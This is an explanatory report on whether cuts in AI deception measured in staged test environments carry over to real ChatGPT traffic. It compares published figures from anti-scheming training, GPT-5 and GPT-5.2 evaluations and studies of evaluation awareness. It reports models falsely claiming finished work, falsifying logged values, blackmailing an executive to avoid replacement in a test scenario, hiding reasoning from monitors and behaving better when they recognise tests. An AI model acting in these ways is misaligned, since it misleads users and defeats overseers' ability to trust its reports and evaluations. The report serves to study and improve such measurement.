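# Whether reductions in AI deception measured in simulated environments carry over to production traffic

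## What do covert deception, simulated environments and production traffic mean here?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes misreport their own work. A reply may describe a check that the model never ran, or omit a fact that would have changed the user's mind. Developers train new models to do this less and, before release, test whether the training worked. Much of this testing uses scenarios that researchers made up, with fictional companies, planted files and contrived instructions. After release, people use the same model for help with homework, spreadsheets and broken code.

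This report examines whether a drop in deception in simulated environments predicts a drop in production traffic. The relevant measurements date from 2025 and 2026, and most were made by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on its own models. Much of the vocabulary is also OpenAI's, and some of its terms need to be distinguished before the numbers can be compared.

### Covert action and deception

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, published a study of scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing another agenda. Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so the researchers counted covert actions as a narrower proxy. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) defines a covert action as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information.

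In a hypothetical example, researchers simulate a logistics firm and give a model the job of clearing a backlog of shipments. The model must log every safety check it skips. It skips four checks to finish on time and writes in the log that all of them passed. This is a covert action because the log matters to the task and the model falsified it on purpose. It would not be a covert action if the model had misread a file and logged the wrong result by accident, even if the mistake badly harmed the firm.

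Deception is the broader term. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, defines it as a user-facing answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In an everyday case, a user pastes in a faulty function and asks for a repair, and the model says it fixed the bug when the code is still broken. The model may have no rival goal or plan when it does this. OpenAI attributes some of this deception to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for answers that a grader approves. Graders make mistakes and sometimes approve a confident bluff, which teaches the model to bluff.

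The categories that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked in ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* show how ordinary such cases are. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, their automated graders found that about 259 in every 100,000 answers claimed to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so. About 207 in 100,000 misstated what a tool had returned or invented a result, and about 8 told the user that the model was working in the background when it was not. Another category, "calculator hacking", covers answers in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as though it had run a search, so the user may well get the right result but be misled about where it came from.

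A study of covert actions and a study of deception measure different things, even if both test the same model. OpenAI's best-known figure, a roughly thirtyfold fall after anti-scheming training, is for covert actions in staged tests. It doesn't estimate how many ChatGPT users receive false reports about their code.

### Chain of thought and monitors

Both definitions depend on the reasoning behind an answer, which often can't be determined from the answer alone. Suppose a user asks where a quotation comes from and the model names the wrong book. This could be an error or a fabrication. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer, can help distinguish the two. The answer is deceptive if that text contains something like "I can't find the source, so I'll offer a plausible title", but merely wrong if the text shows the model settling on the wrong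 title without any sign of doubt. Williams and colleagues classify an answer as a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought itself indicates that the information is untrue.

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of these texts, so developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read the answers, and often the reasoning behind them, and flag deception. Nearly every "deception rate" in this literature is therefore the rate at which a monitor flagged answers. Monitors flag some honest answers and miss some deceptive ones. OpenAI estimated, from an internal set of conversations, that about 81% of the answers flagged by its GPT-5 monitor were deceptive (its precision) and that the monitor caught about 84% of deceptive answers (its recall).

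This matters when two models differ in how much their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. Still, a drop in flags from one model to the next could in principle come from less deception or from less revealing reasoning, and the count alone does not show which.

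### Four kinds of test material

Developers measure deception on material that ranges from wholly invented to wholly real. Simulated environments, which researchers build to see whether a model will deceive, are at the invented end. The OpenAI and Apollo study used more than 180 of them across 26 evaluations. Some staged tests are much simpler than those set in a fictional firm. OpenAI gave GPT-5 questions that called for a web search, disabled the search tool or made it return error codes, and then checked whether the model admitted the problem or made up an answer. OpenAI also removed images and then asked the model about them.

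Each of these tests tempts the model to deceive, and its builders decide how strongly, so the measured rate of deception depends on their choices as well as on the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it picked the tasks in its own coding tests to elicit dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match production. When it tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it also warned against treating results from deliberately difficult environments as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

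Challenging prompts are a step closer to real use because real users wrote them. But developers kept the ones that earlier models had handled badly, so the selection is extreme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of challenging prompts about harassment, while the rate in production was about 63 in 100,000, some 330 times lower. (Harassment is not deception, but the challenging-prompt comparison in their paper covers only disallowed content.) Prompts chosen for an old model's failures also tend to exaggerate a new model's improvement, because the old model was bound to score badly on them.

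Representative prompts avoid that because they are an unselected sample of real conversations, in which developers count how often something happens. To get such a count for an unreleased model, OpenAI replays old conversations, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut off each conversation after the drawn message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer, and a grader labels only that answer. These conversations contain few of the cues that let a model recognise a test. The method is still an approximation, because the user was talking to an older model and cannot react to the new one, and tools such as web search may not behave as they would in the live product.

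Production traffic means the conversations that people have with the released model. OpenAI calls measurement on this traffic "online" and measurement on a fixed set of messages "offline", and it has published both for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster variant, a drop of 64%. In early online trials, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline and online reductions are close, but the offline messages already resembled production traffic, and sycophancy is a different fault from lying about one's work, so the result is encouraging only about transfer between similar kinds of material.

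"Production" usually means only part of production traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A deception rate for ChatGPT from this source therefore covers only the remaining conversations.

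The words "simulated" and "representative" can confuse readers of these documents. In 2025 OpenAI wrote of environments that "simulate" future scenarios, meaning invented ones. In 2026 its researchers wrote of "simulated" deployments, meaning real conversations with the last answer regenerated. A reader who sees "deception fell in simulation" has to find out which is meant, because the two are at opposite ends of the range of pre-release tests. It is safer to use "simulated environment" only for an invented scenario and to call the other a "replayed conversation". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described one set of test conversations as "representative" of production data and, a few lines later, as designed to be more challenging. By the GPT-5.5 card, the description had become "representative of challenging examples", which is accurate but easy to misread.

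### Why developers stage scenarios at all

Researchers use fictional companies, even though replayed conversations are much closer to real use, because the behaviour developers fear most has little opportunity to occur in ordinary chats. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on Apollo's experiments, Meinke (2025) says that to scheme, a model must pursue a goal, understand its own situation, and be able to conclude that deception serves the goal. A request to shorten an email does very little to create these conditions. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that models in deployment had "little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm", and that the common failures were simple ones such as pretending to have completed a task. It expected the danger to grow as models took on longer and more consequential work.

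Sampling real conversations also misses rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay method can detect behaviors only down to about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. A developer could watch for such a failure in the logs after release, but would find it only after it had harmed someone. In a staged scenario, researchers can deliberately create the rare opportunity for such a failure thousands of times, and a falsified log harms no one.

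The remark about little opportunity is also out of date. OpenAI has since paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks because of incidents during that use. It turned the failures into new tests because it considers evaluations most useful when they reflect the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. Simulated environments built this way rely less on guesswork because they start from real incidents.

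### Four things that can carry over

The phrase "the reduction carries over" can express at least four claims. The weakest is that if deception fell in the test, it also fell in production. A stronger claim is that the fold reduction, the old rate divided by the new one, is the same in both, so a fall from 10% to 2% in the test would mean a fivefold fall in production. A claim about the absolute rate, that 2% in the test means about 2% in production, is stronger still in practice. The fourth is a separate claim that if the test had no severe cases, there are none among users.

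Williams and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they judge their forecasts. They score whether a forecast got the direction of change right separately from how close it came to the true rate. They call the second the more ambitious standard, since a forecast with accurate rates also gets the direction right. But a forecast can get the direction right and the rates wrong, as the invented numbers below show. In every row, a staged test found deception falling from 10% with the old model to 2% with the new one, and no severe case in 1,000 runs of the new model.

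| Live traffic, old model to new | Direction | Fivefold reduction | New model's rate of 2% | Severe cases per million answers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.2% | holds | holds | fails: ten times lower | 5 |
| 1% to 0.8% | holds | fails: 1.25-fold | fails | 0 |
| 2.5% to 2% | holds | fails: 1.25-fold | holds | 0 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | fails | fails | fails | 0 |

Which failure matters depends on the decision. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, the training removed four in five deceptions, as the test suggested, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether the training worked. But someone planning for 100 million answers a month would have expected two million deceptive ones and got 200,000. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, the training still helped, but it removed only one in five deceptions, so a press release that promised a fivefold improvement would mislead. In the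 third row, the test matched the new model's rate only by coincidence, because it overstated the old model's rate by a factor of four.

The rate of severe cases does not always follow the overall rate. In the first row, total deception fell fivefold, but five severe cases per million remained. If severe cases were equally rare in the staged test, 1,000 runs would turn up none 99.5% of the time. Real measurements show a similar difference between overall and severe misbehaviour. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4 in severity. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost entirely at low severity, but the rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models and neither reached level 4.

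A count of zero is the hardest of these results to interpret. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave it extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an illegitimate shortcut in the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. This is strong evidence of a large reduction in this kind of exercise. But the test covered two planted services, and OpenAI cautioned that a zero there "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

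## What do the direct comparisons between tests and realistic conversations show?

To see whether a reduction in deception carries over, researchers have to measure the same change in a model both in staged tests and on conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI published two such comparisons in 2025, one in August with the release of GPT-5 and one in September with the anti-scheming study. Each time, deception fell in both settings, but it fell more in most of the staged tests than in the conversations, and the gap was very large in the anti-scheming study. December 2025 figures for a later model, GPT-5.2, however, showed less deception in real traffic but worse results on several staged tests.

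### Anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini

The anti-scheming study used o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025. The simplest way to train such models not to deceive would be to penalise every deception that a grader catches, but OpenAI saw a risk that a model might only learn to deceive more carefully. A model that has learned to hide its scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped scheming.

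The researchers therefore used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read and reason about a written specification, here a short list of rules, before acting. They hoped that a model working from stated principles would also apply them in situations its training had not included.

The abridged specification has nine entries. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, direct or indirect. Others require the model to treat any instruction or pressure to break that ban as a breach of policy, report violations, assume a violation when unsure, and refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. The rest are general principles, such as sharing its reasoning and intentions with people. One of them rules out exceptions for unfamiliar situations, so the model is explicitly instructed to carry the behaviour over to them.

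In the earlier example of the logistics firm, a model trained on the specification should recall the ban when it reaches the log, recognise that the deadline creates pressure to break it, and record honestly that it skipped four checks. If its instructions left no honest way to finish the job, it should stop and tell a person. OpenAI reports that the trained models quoted the specification in their chains of thought and also referred to it in environments that were new to them.

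The team tested the models in environments built independently of the training ones, by different researchers, with different methods and for different uses. Apollo led the evaluations but also built training environments, so the separation was apparently between individual researchers, not between the two organisations. Across the 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

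These are reductions of about 33-fold and 29-fold, although the second figure in each pair is so small that rounding matters. For example, o4-mini's reduction would be 35-fold if its final rate was 0.25% and 25-fold if it was 0.35%, so the published numbers are only precise enough for an estimate of roughly thirtyfold. Some of the few remaining covert actions were serious failures.

The researchers then tested the anti-scheming training on Chat Deception, an internal OpenAI evaluation made up of realistic conversations, including prompts that might lead a model to deceive. For example, a model asked to improve some code might claim an improvement it did not make. The training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, or about 2.2-fold. OpenAI reported only this pair of figures and did not say in its post which of the two models they belong to.

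If the thirtyfold reduction had carried over, about one answer in 100 would still have been deceptive. The actual figure was one in seven. The training removed about 97% of the covert actions in the staged environments and 55% of the deception in Chat Deception. (In percentage points Chat Deception fell further, by 17 points against fewer than 13 for o3 in the staged tests, but a rate that starts at 13% cannot fall by 17 points.)

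OpenAI warned that the two results are not directly comparable, because it measured Chat Deception with a different method. The staged tests counted covert actions, while Chat Deception counted deceptive answers, which can be minor. A grader that flags small overstatements might keep flagging them after the serious lies have stopped, which would make the reduction look smaller than it was.

Suppose that grading flags a fixed share of answers regardless of training, and that all other flagged answers fell thirtyfold. The fixed share would have to be about 13.6% of all answers, because subtracting it from the measured rates of 31.4% and 14.2% leaves 17.8% and 0.6%, a ratio of roughly 30. Nearly every answer still flagged as deceptive after training would then be a grading artefact. A fixed share of 10% would raise the reduction only to about fivefold. Differences in grading could therefore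 account for part of the gap between 30 and 2.2, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet fully understand why a larger reduction was not observed", and said one possible factor was that the models can tell when someone is testing them. The tasks in the test scenarios also differ from what people ask of ChatGPT, which could matter as much.

There was no production rate to compare with for the more serious behaviour that the staged environments were built to provoke. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted in Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025) that the company had not seen consequential scheming of this kind in its production traffic. He acknowledged "petty forms of deception", such as ChatGPT claiming to have done a great job on a website it was asked to build.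 Chat Deception measures the petty kind. Even a thirtyfold fall on that measure would not have shown whether the training prevents a model from falsifying a safety log in a real firm, because nobody had a baseline count of such cases.

### GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI had taken a more direct approach with GPT-5 a month earlier. The comparison here uses the slower reasoning version, which succeeded o3. During training, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. This reverses the incentive to bluff that a careless grader creates.

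OpenAI chose three settings in which its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. In the first, the model received a coding task with an obstacle it could not remove, such as missing network access or a workload far too large to finish. In the second, the model's tools were broken. In the third, the request lacked something essential, such as an image.

The tests used much the same situations. On the impossible coding tasks, graders classed 47% of o3's responses as deceptive and 17% of GPT-5's. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. On questions from the CharXiv benchmark with the images missing, they were 87% and 9%. OpenAI also split the coding tasks by type of obstacle and found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 in 10 of 11 types.

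A fourth test came from outside the company. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer because they are vague, ill-posed or based on a false premise. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. Put the other way round, the share that it missed fell from 56% to 47%, which is a much smaller improvement than in the three tests that resembled the training. (A model that answers an unanswerable question may simply be mistaken, so this is at best a loose measure of deception.)

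OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5. Every type of flagged response was less common in the GPT-5 version except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

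Apollo also ran its staged scenarios on both models. OpenAI reported deceptive actions in about 8% of runs for o3 and 4% for GPT-5, from more than 4,600 runs in total, and cautioned against reading either figure as a production rate. Apollo later revised the averages to 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, because it had adopted a stricter definition of covert action in one environment, an impossible coding task. That change lowered the measured rate in that environment from 57% to 2.1%.

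The revision is a reason for caution about absolute rates. A new definition in one environment out of about two dozen lowered both models' averages by more than a third, although neither model had changed. The September study then gave o3 a rate of 13% on what appears to be the same suite, since it also had 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments. OpenAI did not explain why this is so much higher than the earlier 8%, though the GPT-5 card says its comparison figures come from the latest version of each older model. The ratio between the o3 and GPT-5 rates changed much less, from 2.0 before Apollo's revision to 2.1 after it.

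### The reductions side by side

The table gives the fold reduction for each measurement, calculated from the published rates.

| Change | What was measured | Old rate | New rate | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-scheming training of o3 | Covert actions, staged environments | 13% | 0.4% | 33 |
| Anti-scheming training of o4-mini | Covert actions, staged environments | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 |
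| Anti-scheming training | Deception, Chat Deception set | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Deception, missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Deception, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Deception, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Covert actions, Apollo's staged suite (revised) | 5.12% | 2.46% | 2.1 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Failure to decline, AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 1.2 |
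| o3 to GPT-5 | Flagged deception, representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

The direction is the same in every row, so a developer who predicted only that deception would fall was right in both cases. The tests predicted the size of the fall less reliably. A developer who used the missing-image test to forecast GPT-5's rate of flagged deception in ordinary conversations would have expected a drop from 4.8% to about 0.5%. The broken-tools test would have suggested about 0.9%, and the coding test about 1.7%. The monitor found 2.1%, so the coding test came reasonably close.

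Apollo's suite came even closer, with a 2.1-fold reduction from o3 to GPT-5 compared with 2.3-fold in the representative conversations, even though its fictional scenarios look much less like ChatGPT use than a question with a missing picture does. One reason may be that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on situations very similar to the company's three tests, so those tests mostly measure how well the model learned what it was trained to do. Apollo's scenarios were less similar to that training, so GPT-5's result there may better indicate how much its honesty improved in general.

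The anti-scheming study used new scenarios to test the same behavior it had trained against. Its specification forbade covert actions, and its evaluations counted them. This would explain why it reported a thirtyfold reduction in its test environments but only a 2.2-fold reduction on Chat Deception, even though those environments were also separate from the training environments. If Apollo used essentially the same suite in both studies, the suite predicted the change in conversations well when OpenAI had trained for something else and badly when the training targeted what the suite measures.

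This reading is plausible, but it rests on one good match between averages, which can agree by accident or hide large movements in opposite directions. In Apollo Research's Log Falsification evaluation, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Apollo found that o3 almost never falsified a value, while GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when its instructions stressed that its goal was the only thing that mattered. In one case, GPT-5 made up a "backup refrigerator" and reported its temperature. A developer with only this test would have concluded that GPT-5 was more deceptive than o3, but in representative conversations the monitor flagged GPT-5 less than half as often.

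### How far the two designs support a conclusion

The anti-scheming study compares each model with a version of itself that had one additional stage of training, so any difference between the two, apart from chance, can be attributed to that training. The GPT-5 comparison lacks this major strength. The study's weakness is that Chat Deception includes prompts likely to provoke deception, so 31.4% is far higher than a production rate. If that figure belongs to o3, it is more than six times the 4.8% that OpenAI's monitor flagged for o3 in representative conversations, although the two measurements may also differ in how strictly they define deception.

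The selection of test prompts affects the fold reduction as well as the measured level of deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anti-scheming training removes 90% of made-up citations but only 20% of false claims to have finished coding tasks. If each kind made up half of the deception on a test set, 45% of the total would remain after training, a 2.2-fold reduction. If made-up citations accounted for 80% of the deception among real users, the same training would produce about a fourfold reduction, and if they accounted for 20%, the reduction would be only about 1.5-fold. The Chat Deception result shows that the thirtyfold reduction does not hold on realistic prompts of this kind, but it does not establish that the reduction for ChatGPT as a whole would be 2.2-fold.

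The GPT-5 comparison uses better conversations because OpenAI sampled them to be representative. The 4.8% and 2.1% figures are therefore meant to estimate how often deception occurs in ordinary use, and the ratio between them holds if the monitor was equally reliable on both models. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on impossible tasks, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, some of which could reduce deception on their own.

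The most obvious difference between the models is accuracy. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than o3 did. A model that fixes the user's code can truthfully say that it did. Greater skill helps little in the staged tests, where a model might be asked to describe a missing image and the honest answer is that there is no image. The staged reductions therefore come mostly from changes in how GPT-5 behaves when it cannot succeed, while the 2.3-fold reduction in conversations also reflects GPT-5 succeeding more often. The honesty training alone may have reduced deception in ordinary use by less than 2.3-fold, or by more if other parts of GPT-5's training pushed towards deception and partly cancelled out its effect. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

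One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training in GPT-5. Apollo Research also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model in staged scenarios and found that it took covert actions in 28% of runs, compared with about 2.5% for the standard version. For the representative conversations, OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with o3, so there is no equivalent result.

Neither study measured deception by its trained model in live use. OpenAI published no figures from real users for the retrained versions of o3 and o4-mini, and the 2.1% for GPT-5 comes from a near-final version before launch. Williams and colleagues later compared predictions with traffic after release, but they studied whole new models rather than the effect of a single stage of training. A cleaner test would randomly assign some real users to a model with anti-scheming training and others to the same model without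 it, then count deception in both groups with the same monitor. Both versions would also be tested in the staged environments. This would combine the anti-scheming study's controlled change in training with the GPT-5 comparison's realistic conversations.

### GPT-5.2, where tests and traffic disagreed

For its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI ran its monitors on large samples of traffic from A/B tests held before the release of GPT-5.2. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of real users and compares the results. The card reports a deception rate in production traffic of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, a 4.8-fold reduction.

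The staged tests did not show this improvement. Deception on the coding tasks rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 25.6% with GPT-5.2, and with broken browsing tools it barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%. On questions with missing images, it rose from 34.3% to 88.8% when the prompt set strict rules for the answer's format, and from 34.1% to 54% when the rules were looser. Someone relying on these tests would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would deceive users about as often as GPT-5.1, or more often. In this case, not even the direction of the change carried over from the tests to production.

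OpenAI found partly innocent explanations for the bad results. Some of the missing-image prompts required the model to output only a whole number, so GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and guessed, with no room to mention that the image was missing. In some of the coding tasks, the request did not match the code provided, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole project from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and did not claim success without trying.

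If these explanations are right, the tests recorded a greater willingness to follow instructions as an increase in deception. But they don't explain everything, because deception also rose by 20 percentage points on the missing-image questions with looser rules, where the model was freer to admit the problem. OpenAI also looked for these explanations after seeing the scores, which is reasonable when a result is surprising but makes it easier to explain away a test result that conflicts with a favourable number.

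Real prompts predicted the change in production better than staged ones. OpenAI also tested both models on a set representative of traffic that had previously led ChatGPT to deceive, and deception fell from 11.8% to 5.4%, about 2.2-fold. This set correctly showed a decrease but understated the improvement among real users by roughly half, even though prompts selected for past failures tend to exaggerate progress.

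The previous step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, suggests that no single staged test reliably tracks deception in production. Deception in representative conversations appears to have risen almost fourfold, from 2.1% for GPT-5 to 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The two cards may not have measured it in exactly the same way, but OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 is slightly less deceptive than GPT-5 and significantly less deceptive than GPT-5.1 confirms that GPT-5.1 was the more deceptive of the earlier two models. Rates on the coding and broken-tools tests barely changed, while the rate on the missing-image test rose from 9% to about 34%, also almost fourfold. The missing-image test would have predicted GPT-5.1's deterioration very well, but in the next release its rate rose again while deception in production fell by almost 80%.

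## How much of a measured reduction could come from models recognising tests?

OpenAI suggested that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, might partly explain the gap between the thirtyfold and 2.2-fold reductions in the anti-scheming study. If a model deceives less when it recognises a test, and training makes it recognise tests more often, its measured deception will fall even if it deceives real users as often as before.

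The size of this effect depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour. Researchers have measured both, though seldom in the same model. Awareness that models express in their reasoning seems too rare to explain much of a thirtyfold reduction. Unspoken awareness may be far more common but is much harder to measure.

### The effect of recognition on behaviour

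OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' chains of thought in staged scenarios to test whether reasoning about being evaluated changes their behaviour. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed this reasoning and less often when they added it. Because the researchers made the edits themselves, the difference can't be explained by recognisable scenarios also being less tempting. However, an added line such as "this is probably an honesty test" could also remind the model to be honest, as well as changing how it sees its situation.

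In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers added a notice telling the model to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those runs. In the remaining 13.8%, it reached no conclusion.

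This is only a correlation, because the model sorted the runs itself. It might have been more likely to treat the situation as real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

The notice itself seems to have had a large effect. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, counting every undecided run as blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models may treat a scenario as real unless something prompts them to consider whether it is. If so, training that makes a model consider more often whether it is being tested could greatly reduce its measured misbehaviour.

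The question became more pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deceived less than earlier models in tests but often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo, which tested it before release, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic investigated by suppressing this awareness with activation steering. A language model represents concepts as patterns of numerical activity, and activation steering strengthens or weakens a pattern while the model runs. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers steered the model using patterns associated with evaluations, and others they found by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real.

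Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of steering on honeypots, which are scenarios that bait a model into misbehaving, and on longer audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that steering made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. So at least some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this awareness was not the main reason for the improvement, because the model also did better in tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use.

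Steering works well when a model clearly distinguishes tests from deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers deliberately trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. Steering then made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. With a harmless habit like this, the researchers knew in advance how the model should behave when deployed.

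Results for production models are less clear. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) used contrasts from the same experiment to steer o3 and an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of a model from partway through training. Steering sometimes produced more misaligned actions and sometimes fewer, and in some cases steering in either direction removed them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that "evaluation versus deployment" was probably not the distinction that guided this model's behaviour.

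Evidence from 2026 gives no consistent estimate of the effect either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors and that its internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. By contrast, a forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, says that the internal activity of Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, showed it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning.

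### How often models recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes unprompted awareness, which is how often a model mentions being tested without being asked, from prompted awareness, which is how well it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and the unprompted measure would miss this. The prompted measure can include cases in which the model would never have considered the question on its own.

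Williams and colleagues measured both in transcripts produced by GPT-5.2. They also measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. For prompted awareness, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation. For the other two measures, monitors read the chains of thought. The table also includes the rate for replayed conversations, which comes from OpenAI's summary of the work.

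| Measure, GPT-5.2 | Production traffic | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the production rate | 0.84–76.0% |
| Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the production rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The tests ranged from staged scheming scenarios to public mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the detector recognised almost all of them. It relied largely on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The production conversations it wrongly classified as tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities. In the alignment tests, metagaming occurred in 62% to 76% of runs, more than 500 times as often as in production.

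A researcher could therefore put the share of recognised runs in the same alignment tests at about 1% or nearly 100%, depending on the measure. The figure obtained by prompting GPT-5.2 does not establish that the model was thinking about evaluation while it worked. Someone asked whether a film scene was shot in a studio may answer correctly without having thought about it while watching.

The training of o3 suggests that a model's ability to recognise tests and its tendency to mention them can change separately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. During this stage, which contained no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its ability to tell tests from real transcripts when asked did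 not improve significantly over the same period.

Safety training can also make models more likely to recognise tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that some of the alignment training Apollo studied with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledged that this could explain some of the reduction in deception in its staged tests, and that less of the reduction might therefore transfer to deployment.

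Test recognition is difficult to count even when models put it into words. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was judging it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this, and a monitor that looked only for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed it.

### What the arithmetic allows

If *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, its measured rate of deception is an average of two rates:

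measured rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model deceives in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 16% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of runs, the measured deception rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 16% = 13.2%. If it later recognises 90%, the rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 16% = 3.4%. A developer would report a nearly fourfold reduction, although the model's deception rate in each kind of run had not changed.

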